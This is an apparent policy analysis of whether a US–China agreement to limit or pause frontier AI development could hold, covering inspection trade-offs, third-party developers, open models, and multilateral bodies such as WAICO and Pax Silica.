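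For example, suppose a government would gain 30 from cheating successfully and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. Cheating is then not worthwhile if inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it. If the agreement is worth 10 to each side and inspections that thorough expose secrets worth 7, both sides benefit. Now suppose superintelligence seems closer, so that successful cheating is worth 80. Inspectors then need an 80% chance of catching a cheater. If inspections that thorough expose secrets worth 13, more than the 10 each side gains from the agreement, neither government will sign, even though both would like the limits. An agreement could therefore become impossible as the danger grows.

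An inspector with regular access to a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, which of its customers are intelligence agencies or armed forces, and where its security is weak. A complete register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Few defence ministries would see that as an advantage, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang might, because they want rivals to be able to sabotage each other's projects.

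Devices on the chips could ease the trade-off if they reported only whether a chip was training a large model. In the example, if such devices cut the value of the exposed secrets from 13 to 6, both governments could sign again. But each would have to trust the devices. Chinese officials already suspect that Americans could tamper with imported chips while testing them. Chinese engineers would want to take the devices apart to check that they weren't being used to spy, and American officials would worry that the engineers were learning how to fool them.

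## Whether a two-country deal holds when others can build frontier AI

Even if the US and China agreed on inspections and stopped at today's level of AI, their inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre in Paris, Abu Dhabi or Bengaluru. The incident channel they announced in September also connects only the two countries. If an AI agent run by a French company or a criminal gang broke into a Chinese hospital, the US government could say that the agent wasn't American, but this would be weak evidence because an American attacker would also deny responsibility.

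The channel would still be useful in an American or Chinese accident, even if others were building AI too. A pause is more fragile because one outsider that keeps developing AI can defeat its purpose.

### How a third party can undo a pause

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

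A simple timeline shows what could change those figures. Suppose the leaders want to restart while they are still a few months ahead, and call those months their reserve. Measure the third party's lag in months of progress at the pace before the pause, and its speed as a fraction of that pace. The longest possible pause is then

(lag − reserve) ÷ speed.

With a reserve of three months, the formula gives these results:

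| Who keeps developing AI | Lag at the start | Longest pause at the old pace | Longest pause at half the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, if only the United States pauses | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| The next developer, if both countries pause | 24 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| The same developer, if it can start from an open model | 4 months | 1 month | 2 months |

Chip controls could slow the third party to half its previous pace or less. The third party might also slow down without chip controls, because followers learn from the leaders and would soon run out of new work to copy.

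Better methods have the opposite effect. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a country with a ninth of the chips it needs today will have enough in two years without buying any more. One invention can also save years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

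The last row of the table is a worst case. A follower that downloads a model doesn't have to train it, but still needs chips and skilled people to train a better one. The follower could use the model to help with its research, though, so an open release just before a pause might remove much of the time the pause was meant to provide.

Leaders who care only about preventing superintelligence can wait longer than leaders who want to stay ahead. If superintelligence is 12 months of work beyond the level where they stop, a developer that starts 24 months behind needs 36 months to build it at the old pace. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far away superintelligence is.

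Both governments can foresee this before they agree to anything. In the simplified example of two equal rivals, with W at 1 and C at 5, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each side and racing alone is worth 0.10. Now suppose there is a probability *q* that a third party builds superintelligence while they wait, with the same 15% risk of catastrophe, and that each leader fears a third party's victory as much as its rival's. If this happens, each leader gets −0.75, as if it had paused alone. The pause is then worth

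0.50 × (1 − *q*) − 0.75*q* = 0.50 − 1.25*q*.

This is better than racing alone only if *q* is below 32%. If C rises from 5 to 10, the limit rises to 57.5%. If C stays at 5 but W falls to 0.5, the limit rises to about 60%. Because *q* grows the longer the leaders wait, both might keep a pause in its first year but want to break it in its third. Either might also refuse to pause if it expected the other to resume development first.

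The calculation assumes that the leaders cannot influence the third party, but they could lower *q* by denying that party chips or offering it something in return for stopping.

### Companies, open models and criminals

American and Chinese companies differ from outsiders because their governments can order them to stop. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

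An order to stop doesn't change what a company wants, though. Scher and colleagues write that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him. An executive who thought this way might lobby to end a pause early or move work to a country outside the deal. Engineers could also move. If a pause left thousands of them with little to do, limits on chips alone wouldn't stop a rich country from hiring them and using their knowledge to catch up faster.

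Companies also make decisions that look like foreign policy. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has used Mythos to help 150 organisations in 15 countries protect their systems, and none of the participants was Chinese when the project began. Anthropic set up the project itself, but an official in Beijing could easily mistake its decisions for the US government's.

The June order worked because Anthropic kept its models on its own servers. No government can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. A lasting pause would therefore have to cover the release of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Both governments would find that difficult, because Chinese developers rely on open models to spread their technology and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan praised such models for their "geostrategic value".

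MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use safety talks to press China on open models, because Beijing would see this as a way to hold back its industry. They would rather the two countries work together to secure open models, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Their advice is sensible for an exchange of test methods, but a pause that left out open models could fail within months.

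Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to end a pause by training their own frontier system, since that takes thousands of specialised chips. They are more likely to steal a model or download one. Both governments have reason to prevent this, whichever of them is ahead. After the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on good practice to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". If criminals and terrorists are the main worry, companies in other countries matter as much as American and Chinese ones, because a thief will look for the developer with the weakest security.

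### What the smaller powers want

Washington and Beijing are already competing for the support of other countries. Since late 2025, the United States has led Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains AI needs. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026.

Mistral is Europe's best-known AI developer, but Europe's strongest leverage is in the chip industry. The most advanced chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and Japan also supplies essential equipment. The Cairo Review notes that American chip controls pulled both countries into the rivalry against their will, and that in 2025 they were still resisting parts of the rules. A pause that depended on controlling chips would need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan more than that of most countries with an AI company.

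The European Union has joined Pax Silica. In October, China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani news site citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. No EU country was a member at the time. European governments could gain from keeping ties with both groups, especially if they fear that the United States and China will make rules without them.

The Gulf states have the money and energy to run huge data centres, but they buy their best chips from American companies. Washington can slow them by refusing export licences, though it has less control over chips it has already let them buy. India has many engineers but much less computing power than the leaders. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined Pax Silica in early 2026, so they have some reason to cooperate with Washington, but they would have less reason to accept a pause that kept them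 permanently dependent on foreign models.

Russia is far behind in frontier AI, but its nuclear weapons make it hard to coerce. It is a founding member of WAICO, and the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported in November that the government had formally accepted the agreement. According to the Russian business site Klerk, Russia also promotes its own approach to AI at the United Nations and in groups such as BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies.

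Other countries could also weaken military promises. The understanding about human involvement in military decisions, which AsiaOne covered in November, doesn't apply to Russia or India. American commanders might refuse to slow their weapons down if they expected to face autonomous Russian drones, and Chinese commanders might refuse if they expected to face Indian ones.

Under the new American chip rule, companies headquartered outside the United States now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule mainly targets Chinese developers, but it also gives Washington some control over how quickly these five countries can build AI. Leaders who wanted to enforce a pause could use similar licences. But losing chips because of the US–China rivalry is unlikely to make Indonesia and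 Brazil, both founding members of WAICO, more willing to help Washington later.

### The case for starting with two

The United States and China have most of the AI computing power and talent, so a deal between them would cover the developers closest to building superintelligence. It would also be simpler to negotiate than a wider one, because only one pair of countries would need to trust or check each other, compared with 45 pairs in a deal among ten countries.

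Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by a council on which only the United States and China would initially have seats. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly, although countries with a lot of power or special leverage over AI could join later. They expect promises of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to persuade nearly every other country to sign, and they propose sanctions on those that refuse. This might work if both leaders were frightened enough to enforce the pause together, but it would be much less likely to work if they still spent most of their effort competing for allies.

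The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers some support for this approach. Washington and Moscow drafted much of it while they were still enemies, and nearly every country eventually joined. But India refused, objecting that the treaty let existing nuclear powers keep weapons that it denied to others, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Israel and Pakistan never joined either, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal and built a bomb.

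### Why others might resist

An AI agreement could provoke India's objection again. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese companies keep their existing closed systems, which no other country could legally match. Other governments might reasonably suspect that the United States and China cared as much about preserving their advantage as about safety.

Many governments already object to being left out. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". In Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official demands fair and affordable access to computing power and models for every country, and criticises restrictions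 on technology. Iran has its own reasons for opposing sanctions, but poorer countries that have no dispute with the United States also want access.

Even America's allies may know too little to judge whether a deal is working. The Cairo Review warns that as leading companies keep more of their work secret, allied governments will find it harder to tell how close anyone is to AGI. They would then have to trust the United States and China that a pause was necessary and that both were observing it.

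Scher and colleagues answer that having no agreement could concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A pause enforced by two governments would at least leave time to decide who should have that power. This is a strong argument for a temporary halt that applies to everyone, but it wouldn't justify a deal that stopped other countries while the United States and China continued.

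The objections are also weaker for modest agreements. American and Chinese officials can compare test methods or warn each other of accidents without restricting anyone else, so other countries have little reason to resist. For a pause, it makes sense to start with the two countries but bring others in quickly. If Scher and colleagues are right about how far behind the next developer is, the leaders would have about two years to do so.

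The current positions of the United States and China would make it hard to extend a deal's limits to other countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in October that every country has a right to the basic capabilities it needs to develop AI independently, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak* (2026). Beijing would have to explain why that right didn't include training a frontier system. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

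### Routes from two countries to many

Governments could widen a deal through four existing kinds of organisation. None of them could enforce a pause at the start of December 2026.

| Route | Members | What it could contribute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia but not the United States | Training and access for poorer countries | Founded in July; still being set up |
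| US-led groups | Pax Silica includes the EU but not China | Control over chips and the machines that make them | Pax Silica exists; a wider coalition on AI rules is only an idea |
| UN bodies | All UN members can take part | Shared evidence and a place for every country to speak | Advisory panel and dialogue created in 2025 |
| Network of AI institutes | The United States, Britain, the EU and others, but not China | Common test methods | Running since November 2024 |

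WAICO has grown quickly. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says it aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The number of signatories later reached 38. That figure is better supported than the membership of about 50 that the Syrian state news agency SANA attributed to Pakistan's foreign minister. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as outside the UN system, though the founding agreement promises to uphold the UN Charter.

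China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to ratify it. Delegates met in Beijing later that month, and Pakistan's minister expected the first board meeting in mid-December.

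Most of WAICO's work so far has focused on spreading AI. At its launch, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Benefits like these could give poorer countries a reason to join a wider agreement, and WAICO could help distribute them. But countries that joined to get more AI probably won't want the same organisation to limit it. China's ambassador has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, but Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest the US won't.

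The American-led Pax Silica, by contrast, brings together countries that matter to the chip supply, so its members could slow a third party by refusing to sell it hardware. But the group exists partly to keep those supplies secure from China, and Beijing is very unlikely to let it inspect Chinese data centres. Participants at the 2026 G7 summit also floated a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. MacCarthy and Schonander want both that coalition and WAICO to stay separate from the bilateral safety talks. For a pause, though, the United States and China would eventually have to coordinate their groups, each persuading its own partners to comply.

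The United Nations can include everyone, but it has little power to make its strongest members do anything. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue among governments. The panel could give smaller countries evidence about AI's dangers that doesn't come only from Washington or Beijing. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a developer to stop. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. Russia could therefore block enforcement even if the United States and China both wanted it.

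Networks of technical institutes are probably the easiest way to widen the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think the US–China dialogue could eventually become a larger network, with no power to regulate, in which specialists from different governments meet often to compare methods. The institutes that founded the existing network in 2024 left China out, and in February 2025 China presented a network of its own safety organisations at a summit in Paris. The two networks could begin with joint tests of open-weight models and later agree on how to describe an AI incident, so that a warning from France or India would mean the same thing in Washington and Beijing.
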